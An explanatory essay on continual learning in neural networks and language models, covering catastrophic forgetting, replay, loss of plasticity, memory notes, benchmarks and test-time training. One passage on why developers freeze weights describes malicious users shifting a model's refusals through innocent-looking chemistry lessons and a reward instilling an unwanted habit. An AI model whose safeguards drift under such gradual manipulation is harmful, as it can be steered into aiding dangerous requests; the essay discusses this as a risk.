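A continual learner can still forget things. A person's French fades over years of disuse and comes back fairly quickly with practice, whereas a neural network can lose a skill within minutes just from learning another one.

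### One weight, two tasks

A network with a single weight, w, shows how this happens. It multiplies its input by w. In task A, the input is 1 and the correct output is 3, so w should be 3. In task B, the input is 2 and the correct output is 2, so w should be 1. The error is the square of the difference between the network's output and the correct one.

Training on task A brings the weight to 3. The developer then trains the network only on task B, with a step size of 0.05. At first the network outputs 6 instead of 2, and the slope of the error is 16, so the first step moves the weight to 3 − 0.05 × 16 = 2.2.

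| Steps of training on B | Weight | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 16.00 |
| 1 | 2.20 | 0.64 | 5.76 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 1.64 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 1.43 | 2.46 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 3.95 | 0.00 |

The calculation uses only the error on B, so the weight moves just as far as it would if A didn't exist.

No single weight can solve both tasks, so some forgetting was inevitable here. But networks also forget when they could learn both skills. Suppose we add a second weight, v, so that the network's output is w × input + v. It can now solve both tasks with w = −1 and v = 4. If both weights start at zero, however, training on A brings each of them to 1.5, and training on B then moves them to 0.5 and 1. This gives the right answer for B but 1.5 instead of 3 for A. Many pairs of weights solve B, and training stops at the first one it reaches.

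The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the problem in 1989 with a network that learned simple addition. They taught it 17 sums that included a 1, and then 17 that included a 2. As the network learned the new sums, it lost the old ones.

Language models have billions of weights, but their skills share many of them. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of models with one to seven billion weights, in which repeated fine-tuning damaged knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. The damage was worse in the larger models in that range. The paper also describes a study which found that some of the apparent loss was recoverable, because the model still had the knowledge but had stopped applying it properly to the task.

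### Stability, plasticity and replay

The obvious remedy is to make the weights harder to change, but then the network learns new tasks less well. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability, which protects old skills, and plasticity, which allows new ones. In the network with one weight, a developer could add a penalty for moving the weight away from 3. If the penalty stopped the weight at 2, the network would output 2 instead of 3 for task A, and 4 instead of 2 for task B.

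With more weights, a model can more easily learn new skills without losing old ones. Some methods estimate which weights the old skills depend on and mainly protect those. Others give each task its own weights. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Static Models* that separating tasks protects old skills well but makes it harder for one skill to help with another.

The standard remedy is replay, which means mixing old examples with the new ones. If the network with two weights alternates between tasks A and B, it eventually reaches −1 and 4 and gets both right. Replay also works at a much larger scale. Hou and colleagues report that models with 405 million and 10 billion weights could absorb large new collections of text with almost no loss on the old material when developers mixed in a small share of the old text and temporarily raised the step size again.

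Replay requires extra computing power, because a repeated example takes as much work to process as a new one. Suppose that each day a system learns one new batch of material and replays every earlier batch once. In a year it processes 66,795 batches instead of 365, or 183 times as many. It could replay only a small sample each day, but then it would repeat any given example less often as the collection grew.

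Replay also requires the system to keep the old data. Chen and colleagues count storage and privacy among its main drawbacks. A model that learned from a hospital's conversations might need last year's patient records, including some the hospital was supposed to delete, to retain what it learned from them. Some methods generate imitation examples instead, which helps only if the imitations preserve what mattered in the originals.

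### Networks that stop learning

Even a network that never forgot anything could become worse at learning new things after long training, a problem called loss of plasticity. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and four colleagues showed this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart, and after each task they tested it on new photographs of the same two kinds.

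Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. Forgetting can't explain the drop, because each test covered what the network had just been learning. The team found that many units had stopped responding to differences between inputs, so they contributed nothing useful. The weights had also grown large, and the units' outputs had become less varied.

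A new network starts with a variety of random units, and ordinary training gradually uses up this variety. The team's method, continual backpropagation, keeps replenishing it. The algorithm scores each unit by how strongly it has responded lately and how large its outgoing weights are. Every so often, it replaces a few of the lowest-scoring units with new random ones. A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it doesn't disturb the network's output. The algorithm also won't replace a new unit for a while, so it has time to become useful. Networks trained this way kept learning new pairs well through thousands of tasks.

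These networks were tiny compared with language models, so we can't infer from the result how soon a large model in constant use would have the same trouble.

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton goes further and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The ImageNet experiment isn't evidence for this, because it didn't test whether the networks remembered earlier pairs. A method that identifies useful units could in principle protect them as well as replace useless ones. But the 2024 scoring rule relies on recent activity, so a unit that matters only for an old skill would get a low score if the network hadn't used that skill for a while. A cure would need a better way to distinguish useless units from those that are only temporarily inactive.

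Sutton and Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. They want to build a mind with a trillion weights that never stops learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. A single high-end chip for running language models can use 700 watts.

Sutton thinks the term "continual learning" is odd because all learning is continual. Asawa has a related complaint that most researchers try to make a finished model adapt, although nobody designed it to. He suggests, as a hypothesis, training a model to be a continual learner from the beginning and letting its weights keep changing in deployment.

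### Why developers freeze the weights

Developers would have reasons to freeze their models even if forgetting were solved. One reason is that ordinary use rarely provides a clear learning signal. For example, a user who stops replying may have got what they wanted or may have given up. Even a clear signal can teach the wrong thing. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a case in which rewarding a "Nerdy" conversational style made a model more likely to bring up goblins. A less obvious habit could spread through millions of conversations before anyone noticed.

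Malicious users are another reason, and they wouldn't have to feed the model anything obviously harmful. In an example from Pacchiardi and colleagues, a series of innocent-looking chemistry lessons gradually shifts which requests the model refuses.

Giving each customer a separate model would contain the damage but be expensive. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, so copies for a million customers would take up 2 million terabytes. The developer would also lose much of the savings from processing many customers' requests together on the same weights. Storing only a small set of changes for each customer, a thousandth of the model's size, would reduce the total to 2,000 terabytes. If all customers shared one set of changing weights, they would need almost no extra storage, but one company's secrets or peculiar accounting rules could turn up in another company's answers.

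Fixed weights also make testing easier. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains that evaluators can examine the same model that people will use, and their results stay valid until the next update. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider retesting after every change infeasible if changes are frequent and differ between users.

By December 2026, no leading developer appears to have released a general-purpose model whose weights change as people use it. Among commercial products, Cursor probably comes closest by frequently replacing its Composer model.

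### A score of zero

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how far AI was from the abilities of a well-educated adult. They scored models on ten broad abilities taken from research on human intelligence, each weighted 10%. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, which the paper defines as the ability to stably acquire and keep new information from recent experience.

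This ability covers linking things together (such as a user and that user's preferences), remembering the gist of stories and events, and recalling material word for word. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) lists a score of zero for both models on each of these three parts.

A score of zero doesn't distinguish a poor learner from a system that can't learn at all, and the essay *Continual Learning* points out that Hendrycks and colleagues give little detail about their scoring. The essay also argues that nobody can predict when AGI will arrive, because a score that stays at zero provides no trend to extrapolate. That objection was fair in 2025, but researchers have since built tests that give partial credit.

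### What experience adds to a score

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed of these tests and comes from researchers at Berkeley, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the company Snorkel AI. It has six series of tasks in which earlier problems contain lessons for later ones. In one, an AI system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels, such as "vrf" for a verified purchase. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries for each question, and its reward is the share it leaves unused. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong. Other series involve fixing software, predicting furniture sales and playing poker against an opponent with exploitable habits.

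A high reward doesn't prove that a system learned anything, because a stronger model does better from the start. The researchers therefore run every system twice, once with its experience intact and once with a reset before each problem. The difference between the two average rewards is the gain, which they divide by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

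If a system saves 40% of its queries without experience and 55% with it, and the maximum is 100%, its normalised gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. Education researchers have used the same measure to compare physics courses.

The simplest method, which leaves the whole history in the context window, did best. The main alternatives were Anthropic's coding program Claude Code and two systems that manage memories automatically, Mem0 and ACE.

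| Method | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Whole history in context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $50 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| Whole history in context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | $15 |

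The margins of error are several points wide, so the order near the top is uncertain. It is clearer that spending more on memory didn't reliably help, since ACE cost twice as much as the best system but gained a third as much.

The failures involved both stability and plasticity. While forecasting sales, one system lowered an estimate it judged too high, found the new one too low, and returned to the first instead of trying a value in between. Another had a notepad but dismissed relevant information about a medical study because it wrongly concluded that the information belonged to a different study. In Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026), Asawa says models struggled to revise what they had learned about the database even after being told it had changed.

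The 25% figure isn't measured against human performance, because no human score is available yet. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page says the company is working on one for some of the tasks. Even a perfect learner would score below 100%, because it would have to answer the first questions without any experience and relearn parts of the database after the change. The benchmark also doesn't require learning to last beyond the run. The winning method kept everything in one continuous history, so it would lose all its gains when the session ended unless that history was saved. Nobody had yet tested a system that changes its weights.

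The public leaderboard also has no results for any model released after April 2026. Anthropic used the benchmark when it released Claude Fable 5 in June. In an interview, Snorkel AI reports that Fable did better than Opus and Sonnet when each managed its own memory, but it doesn't give the scores.

A newer test suggests that gains from experience can depend heavily on help. *AhaBench* (2026) keeps the final test the same and varies what the model experiences beforehand. Experience clearly helped some models, most of all Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which scored 12.57 points higher than it did on the same problems without preparation. But every model did much better with hints than after the researchers removed them.

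Asawa expects systems that manage their context to overcome many of their current failures fairly soon. He thinks changing the weights will work better in the long run, but he considers learning from few examples a more basic problem than forgetting.

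## Learning through notes and long contexts

Saved notes already help frozen models handle recurring situations fairly well. People disagree about whether a model could ever use notes to learn a subject that is missing from its weights.

### One lesson, from mistake to use

Suppose a bank has an AI agent that answers its customers. A customer who has lost her card while travelling asks for a new one, and the agent orders the standard replacement, which goes to her home address. After the conversation, a supervisor marks the case as wrong and adds that the agent should have sent an emergency card to her hotel. The harness then asks the model to write down what it should have done:

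*WHEN a customer has lost a card while travelling and needs one before going home, THEN order an emergency card and send it to where the customer is staying.*

The harness saves this rule in a database, along with a question that a later search might match, such as "What do I do about a card lost abroad?" The next week, another customer says someone stole his wallet in Lisbon. The model searches the database before acting, the harness puts the rule into the context window, and the model orders an emergency card.

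The bank is invented, but the WHEN–THEN format comes from *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), which tested such a system. Its agent can save notes only after a conversation has ended, so that it doesn't record a confident mistake before the outcome is clear.

The loop can still fail at any point. The model may draw the wrong lesson, or the search may miss the rule because the rule uses the word "lost" and the customer says "stolen". The model may also find the rule but wrongly apply it to someone who lost a card at home.

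### Files, searches and prompts that rewrite themselves

The simplest place for a lesson is an instruction file, which the harness puts into the context window at the start of every session. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, reads a file called CLAUDE.md, where a programmer or the model can record how to run a project's tests. The model always has these notes in context, but every line takes up space in every session, and irrelevant lines can distract the model. One user found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up notes that had nothing to do with the question.

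A skill file contains instructions, and sometimes code, for one kind of task. The model sees a short description and opens the rest only if it seems relevant to the task. This saves space, but the model has to recognise when a skill applies. *ContinualSkillBench* tests agents that build up such skills in five domains, each with 100 related subtasks of increasing difficulty. Doing the subtasks in sequence generally helped, but the benefit varied greatly between models and domains.

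A memory store can hold far more than the context window, so the system has to choose which notes to retrieve. A search that compares words will miss a note about "chargebacks" when a customer mentions a "disputed payment". A search that compares meanings will find it, but may also return notes on the same topic that don't apply. Neither kind of search can detect that a note about fees is a year out of date.

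Writing notes also loses information. In the Continual Learning Bench experiments, Asawa and colleagues gave some models a notepad instead of the whole history. That cut GPT-5.4's normalised gain by more than half, to 7.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by about seven points, to 18.2%. With the notepad, Sonnet carried more of what it had learned into new versions of a task but adapted less well within each version.

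Other methods let a model rewrite its own instructions. Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues introduced one called GEPA in 2025. It runs a prompt on a few tasks, then has a model read the transcripts and scores and write a better prompt. It keeps any prompt that does best on at least one task, because a prompt with a mediocre average may still contain a useful idea. Agrawal's team reported better average results than a common form of reinforcement learning, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. But GEPA needs tasks that it can run and score repeatedly, which is impractical when a person has to do the scoring, such as a podcast host judging 50 versions of the same edit.

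ACE, the expensive system that did poorly on Continual Learning Bench, keeps a "playbook" of separate entries. After each task, a model reviews what happened and makes small additions or changes, leaving the rest of the playbook as it was. Qizheng Zhang and colleagues designed it this way in 2025 because rewriting a whole prompt can ruin it. In one of their experiments, an agent that had accumulated 18,282 tokens of notes was solving 66.7% of its tasks. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and the success rate fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved with no notes.

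Small edits prevent that kind of collapse, but they don't guarantee useful lessons. Asawa and colleagues found that almost all of ACE's gain came from repeating the same version of a task, and that very little of it remained when the task changed to a new version.

### Learning from a verdict or a correction

Tablan and colleagues tested the WHEN–THEN system on 97 simulated banking conversations. Another AI model plays the customer, and the agent can search about 700 policy documents. The agent succeeds if the bank's database ends up in exactly the right state. Each agent worked through the full set of tasks four times.

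One agent had no memory. After each conversation, a second agent found out only whether it had succeeded, so after a failure it could record what to avoid but not what to do instead. A third also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The table gives the average success rate over all four rounds. The last column shows how each model did with a finished set of notes that the other model had written from corrections.

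| Model | No memory | Verdicts only | Corrections | The other model's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | – | 39.7% | 31.4% |

The averages understate the improvement, because the first round began with an empty memory. Sonnet solved 26 tasks in the first round and 48 in the fourth. Mistral went from 9 to 23, with a small dip in the third round. On several tasks that Mistral never solved without memory, it failed once, received the correction, and then succeeded three times in a row.

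Mistral did better with Sonnet's notes than with its own. This is partly because it had all of Sonnet's notes from the start, but even in the fourth round it reached only 23.7% with its own. Both models had received the correct answer after every failure, so Sonnet may have written more useful rules. If so, memory systems should improve as models do, without any change to the database.

All three researchers work for The Memory Company, which sells memory systems and made the one in the experiment, though they have released their data and test program. The test also favoured memory, because the feedback was always correct and each task came up four times. The customer's wording varied, so the agent had to recognise the situation rather than repeat a conversation, but the situation and the right response stayed the same.

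The lessons seem to have been narrow. By the end of the first round, an agent had notes from dozens of other tasks, yet neither model did clearly better than it had without memory. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on its own rule. That is plausible, but it means the experiment shows an agent remembering how to handle particular cases rather than getting better at banking in general.

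Sonnet also failed 49 tasks in the fourth round, even though it had received the right actions after each earlier failure. Finding and following a good note is evidently hard too. Other researchers had found that the best models solved only about 40% of these tasks even when given the relevant policies.

### When one task's lesson meets another

How much memory appears to help depends on how the tasks in a test are related. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) controls this by building sequences in which later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. For example, a coding agent might write a function for reading dates and later need it in a larger program. The paper compares these sequences with ordinary ones, which don't guarantee that anything will be reusable.

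The ordinary sequences did little to distinguish good memory designs from bad ones, but the controlled sequences showed more clearly which designs could learn. On ordinary sequences and on tasks kept out of the learning sequence, memory often helped only slightly and sometimes made agents worse. Strong results on a sequence full of reusable parts may therefore be a poor guide to performance in a job where each day's work is unrelated to the last.

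*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested agents that repaired code from several families of tasks, and found that instructions learned in one family sometimes hurt performance in another. Across 27 sequences in random order, keeping a separate memory for each family raised average performance by 0.063 compared with one shared memory, and by 0.055 compared with never updating the memory. Agents with a shared memory therefore did slightly worse than agents that never updated theirs. Separate memories reduce this interference, but they also prevent useful lessons in one family from helping in another.

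Checking notes before saving them can help as well. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) reports that memory raised an agent's pass rate on the drift CLBench test from 39% to 70% and cut its queries per task from 8.8 to 5.6. Another version of the system investigated the environment while writing its notes, instead of relying only on the record of what the agent had done. On one task, an agent without memory made seven queries and failed. An agent with ordinary notes succeeded after nine queries, and one with checked notes succeeded after two.

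### The case that notes are enough

Some people think better versions of these methods will do most of what we want from continual learning, without changing the model's weights during use. They call this the "prosaic" route. After each task, the model writes a few short notes that stay in its context window and detailed documentation that it can open when needed, much as an employee leaves good handover documents for a successor.

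Space isn't an immediate problem. Suppose a model has a context window of a million tokens and reserves half of it for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of permanent notes for each, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then, the developer may have released a new version that has a longer context window and can shorten the notes. If most notes just point to a document, the model may need only 1,000 tokens a day, and the space will last 500 days.

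A bigger problem is that writing good notes is hard. A model has to work out which things it learned only in the current session, and guess how it will interpret a short reminder of them in a future one. Developers could train this skill with reinforcement learning. One copy of the model would do a task and write notes, and its reward would depend on how well another copy did a task with those notes. The second copy's task would sometimes be similar and sometimes unrelated, so that the model also learned when to ignore a note.

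This case is strongest for knowledge that people can write down, such as a client's odd habits. Patel's saxophone student is a counterexample, because instructions can't replace practice. Even supporters of this approach accept that notes mainly supply information, and that general ability improves only when the developer trains the next model.

### A model that has never seen a matrix

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks notes, however good, can't replace learning in the weights. He imagines a language model whose training data contained nothing about linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, or anything that depends on it. The model is then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes confidently predicts that it couldn't answer difficult questions that the books don't answer, or develop the subject further.

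His reason is that the concepts build on each other. A student can't understand eigenvectors without knowing how to multiply a matrix by a vector, and that requires knowing what a matrix is. Most sentences in the textbook connect one unfamiliar idea to another, so at first they make no sense. As the student studies over several weeks, her brain changes, and a sentence that meant nothing in the first week becomes obvious in the sixth. A frozen model has to interpret the same sentence with the same weights every time.

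The model also has a limited number of steps to do so. It produces each token in one forward pass, which runs the input through a fixed series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Suppose a model has 100 layers and needs ten of them to work out each new concept from the previous one. It can get through a chain of ten concepts in one pass, but not a chain of 30. If it had learned the concepts in training, its weights would let it recognise "eigenvector" in the first few layers and use the rest to work on the question.

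Byrnes doesn't think reasoning in writing solves this. For each new token, the model starts again at the first layer, with unchanged weights, and has to make sense of the textbooks and its own notes "with fresh eyes", so the notes are in effect a few more pages of textbook. He compares them to notes that a trained mathematician sends back in time to her younger self, who would still need weeks to learn the subject.

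He accepts that in-context learning can imitate a few steps of training, but his claim is about long periods of learning, in which thousands of steps build on one another. He therefore doubts that a data centre full of frozen models, sealed off for the equivalent of a century, would produce whole new fields of science, as he thinks human geniuses would.

### Can written reasoning replace changed weights?

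Byrnes's critics accept that a single forward pass has a limited number of steps but argue that written reasoning removes the limit. The last layer's result determines the next token, which then goes back into the first layer. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore perform up to 100,000 sequential steps. It could work out what a matrix is, write that down, and use the explanation to work out the next concept.

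The difficulty is that each token carries little information. A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries at most about 17 bits, whereas a layer's output consists of thousands of numbers. The model has to spell out a new idea over many tokens, and later passes have to reconstruct it.

Another reply is that later passes can build on earlier ones. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token at every layer and uses them when processing later tokens. If it writes a good explanation of matrices, the results stored at the end of that explanation could represent the concept and have much the same effect as changed weights. A long context can hold as many stored numbers as a fairly large model has weights. A model with 100 layers that stored 2,000 numbers per layer for each token would have 200 billion after a million tokens.

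But a layer can't use stored results from deeper layers. When the model processes a new token, its fourth layer has no access to what its 90th layer computed for an earlier token. The early layers can use a new concept only if a few layers were enough to extract it from the text. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether any text would let a model with no training on matrices extract the concept of eigenvectors within a few layers.

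Byrnes thinks no such text exists, since textbooks already contain the best explanations people have found. A critic replies that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and to try a different explanation when one fails. The critic concedes that this might be very inefficient, and that the models of the time would fail the linear algebra test.

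The argument about layers seems to me to show that learning this way is inefficient, not that it is impossible. A chain of 30 concepts can become many short chains if the model can write a summary of each concept that is quick to read. Experiments are needed to find out whether it can do this for a whole subject.

The critic also doubts that AI needs to learn this much while in use. AI research already has well-developed concepts from statistics, computer science and machine learning, and current models have these in their weights. So even if Byrnes is right about linear algebra, a frozen model might still be able to automate most AI research.

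### Models with a missing subject

Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it. The closest tests use models trained only on old text. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released one such model, Talkie, in April 2026. It has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931 (Willison, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). Telling a modern model to act as if it were 1930 wouldn't be an adequate substitute, because this doesn't reliably remove later knowledge (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). Talkie's developers avoided the latest software for reading scanned pages because it can insert modern facts into old text.

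Talkie's training data contains no Python, a programming language from 1991. The developers' own page, also called *Introducing talkie*, describes a test in which they put Python functions into the context window as examples and asked for new ones. They gave this test to pairs of models with the same design, one trained on old text and the other on the web. In one success, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model trained on old text correctly wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

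So a model can do something useful with a kind of notation it met only in its context window, but this is much less than Byrnes asks for. The solution required one small change to an example, and books from before 1931 cover ciphers, alphabets and subtraction. The test also counted a problem as solved if the model got it right at least once in 100 tries, so a model with a 1% chance of success on each try would be credited with solving a problem about 63% of the time.

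Another experiment removed a subject from a model's training data and later restored it. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a model with 7 billion weights trained on almost no Rust, another programming language. At first, 17.6% of its attempts at Rust compiled, meaning they passed the language's basic checks, compared with 44.7% for a model trained on unfiltered data. After both models trained on another 500 million tokens of ordinary text, including some Rust, the filtered model's rate rose to 37.4%, close to the other's 41.1%. At three points where the two models were equally accurate on Rust terms, the filtered model had read between 13% and 28% as much Rust as the other.

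A model that already knows a lot about programming can therefore learn a missing language from much less material, at least when training changes its weights. Rust shares many concepts with other languages, so linear algebra would presumably be harder to learn for a model that had seen no related mathematics. A useful next step would be to give the filtered model a Rust textbook in its context window, train a copy on the same textbook, and compare the two on problems the book doesn't cover. If the trained copy did much better, that would support Byrnes's view.

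### A new construction in an old field

Byrnes also said mathematicians seemed to agree that language models, despite their impressive achievements, had so far not come up with useful new conceptual frames.

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many problems of finding the best arrangement or schedule, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no fast way to do it. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

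This is strong evidence against the idea that AI can only rearrange constructions it has seen before. It is weaker evidence against what Byrnes said, because a construction is a mathematical object built for a particular purpose, whereas a conceptual frame, such as the idea of a matrix, is a new way to think about many problems. The construction could still be the start of a new frame. Mathematicians usually find that out by trying an idea on other problems, and they have had only two months to try this one.

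The proof is also evidence about learning in context, because the AI had to reason at length about an object that no training text described. If its weights stayed fixed throughout, it must have done this using its context window, which is more than we would expect from Byrnes's account of unfamiliar concepts. However, we can't tell from the proof whether OpenAI trained the system further on partial results during the work.

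The AI also didn't have to learn complexity theory from a textbook in its context window. Decades of work on the conjecture and related problems were available for its training, so the new construction was unfamiliar but most of the ideas around it were not. In Byrnes's thought experiment, the AI would lack those background ideas too.

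## Networks with parts that learn while they run

Byrnes objects to notes because a frozen model has to interpret everything it reads with the same weights. Several research groups have built networks that partly avoid this problem by training a small part of the network on the text it is reading, which is a form of test-time training.

The part that changes is usually a memory module, a small neural network inside the larger one, trained on the incoming text. For each token or small batch of tokens, an algorithm measures the module's error and adjusts its weights. The full network then uses the adjusted module to predict what comes next.

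### One step by hand

The update rule is the one from pretraining, applied only to the module:

new memory = old memory − (step size × slope of the error on the current token)

*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version that many later designs share. The network turns each token into a key and a value, both lists of numbers. The memory should produce the value when it receives the key, and its error is the squared difference between the value and what it produces. The network can later look something up by giving the memory a similar key.

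Suppose that in a story, Ana's locker is number 6 and Ben's is number 2. Ana's key is (1, 0) and Ben's is (0.6, 0.8). The memory has two weights, both zero at first. It multiplies each weight by the matching number in the key and adds the results.

For Ana, the memory outputs 0 instead of 6, so the slope for the first weight is 2 × (0 − 6) × 1 = −12. With a step size of 0.5, that weight rises to 6. The second weight stays at zero because the second number in Ana's key is zero. For Ben, the memory now outputs 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, which is 1.6 too high. The slopes are 1.92 and 2.56, so both weights fall.

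| After reading about | First weight | Second weight | Answer for Ana | Answer for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Ben | 5.04 | −1.28 | 5.04 | 2 |

The memory has learned Ben's number and lost some of Ana's because their keys overlap, which is a small example of catastrophic forgetting. Larger memories and more distinct keys reduce the forgetting.

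Before deployment, ordinary training teaches the rest of the network how to use the memory. The developers let the memory update itself on training texts, then measure the whole network's prediction error. To reduce that error, they adjust everything else, including how the network makes keys and values, so the network gets better at learning from a text.

### Reading long texts and practising on puzzles

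Sun and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce the computation needed to read long texts. Standard language models use attention, which stores a key and a value for every token and compares each new token with all the stored keys. This gives nearly perfect recall, but the computation per token grows with the length of the text. With a fixed-size memory, it stays the same however long the text is.

Words late in a book should be easier to predict than early ones, because the model has more earlier text to use. Sun and colleagues found that their models' predictions kept improving over 32,000 tokens, as a standard model's did, while those of Mamba, an earlier design with a fixed-size memory, stopped improving after 16,000. The test measured how well the models used earlier text, not whether they had gained a new skill.

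The paper also contains a proof that if the memory is a single grid of weights that starts at zero, and the algorithm computes every slope from that starting point, the result is identical to linear attention, an existing way of processing text. So whether a network is training its weights or only reading depends partly on how we describe it.

A different form of test-time training, also from 2024, did aim at new skills. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ekin Akyürek's team applied it to ARC puzzles. The system made altered copies of a puzzle's few examples, trained the model on them, then attempted the puzzle. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used a similar idea in mathematics. It generated easier variants of a hard problem, practised on them with reinforcement learning, and reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International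 Mathematical Olympiad.

In this form, the model gets better at the task by practising, which is much closer to what a keystone capability requires. But such systems go back to their original weights after each problem, because the problems are independent.

### A memory that responds to surprise

In the basic update rule, the memory changes most when its prediction is badly wrong. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, treat the size of the slope as a measure of surprise. They were concerned that after one very surprising moment the slopes can become tiny, so the memory misses important details that follow. Their design therefore carries some of the surprise forward, and also makes old memories fade:

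surprise = (share carried over × previous surprise) − (step size × slope)

new memory = (1 − decay) × old memory + surprise

Suppose the memory is a single weight of 4 and the right value is 6, with a key of 1. The slope is −4. Suppose also that the previous surprise was 2, the share of it carried over is 0.5, the step size is 0.25 and the decay is 0.1. The new surprise is then 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2, and the new memory is 0.9 × 4 + 2 = 5.6. Even if the next token is predictable, half of the new surprise carries over and changes the memory again. The network sets the share and the decay for each token, so it can clear the memory when the subject changes.

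In the main tests, the model had to find an item, such as a number, hidden in a long stretch of irrelevant text. At 16,000 tokens, the best version of Titans found the item 95% to 98% of the time in three versions of the test. The layers from Sun and colleagues found it 88%, 4% and 0% of the time. In a harder test, where the model had to combine facts scattered through a very long document, a small Titans model trained for the task beat far larger models, including GPT-4. This test requires some reasoning as well as recall, but the model still doesn't have to learn a new skill.

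Google researchers published Titans at the end of 2024 without the code, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri rebuilt a small version for *Titans Revisited* (2025). The memory helped in most of their comparisons, though the full design didn't always beat older models. They also froze the rest of the network and continued training only the memory, using news articles. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further training slowly lowered it.

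Di Nepi and colleagues suspect that the frozen parts kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory. Their texts were at most 512 tokens long, so a larger system might do better. Still, they tested directly for learning that builds up over time and found essentially none.

### Studying a book in advance

A memory can also be trained before anyone needs it. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) addresses the amount of memory that attention uses. A Llama model with 70 billion weights needs 84 gigabytes of memory to answer one question about a text of 128,000 tokens. If many people ask about the same text, it makes sense to use computing power once to train a compact substitute.

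A cartridge is a small set of keys and values that replaces the larger set the model would compute from a text. Training changes only the cartridge and leaves the model frozen. The team first trained cartridges to predict the text word for word. These cartridges memorised the text perfectly but made the model worse at answering other kinds of question. The team then had the model generate questions and answers about the text, and trained the cartridge so that the model's predictions matched those it made with the text in its context window. On tests with texts of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, cartridges trained this way worked as well as having the text in context and used 38.6 times less memory.

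One test involved a new skill, translating into English from Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The team made a cartridge from a 484,000-token textbook, which was too long for the model's context window. With the cartridge, the model scored 11 points higher on a 100-point measure of translation quality than it did with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in context. Its score was just as high with a well-chosen selection from the book in context.

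This bears on Byrnes's argument about linear algebra. Training a cartridge can overcome the limit on what a model's early layers can use, because it adjusts the keys and values at every layer to reduce errors in the final output. But the training aims to match what the model would predict with the text in view, so it is unlikely to give the model a much deeper understanding than it could get by reading the text.

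A cartridge does outlast the session, since it is a file the developer can load again. But it doesn't learn from use. Someone has to choose the text and run the training beforehand.

### Fast parts and slow parts

In most models, attention responds to every token while the trained weights never change. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes these as two extremes and proposes adding parts that update at rates in between. Its model, HOPE, combines a version of Titans that adjusts its own update rule with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. One block might update every 500 tokens and another every 2,000. When new material overwrites something in a fast block, a slower one may still hold it, and training can pass it back to the fast block's starting weights.

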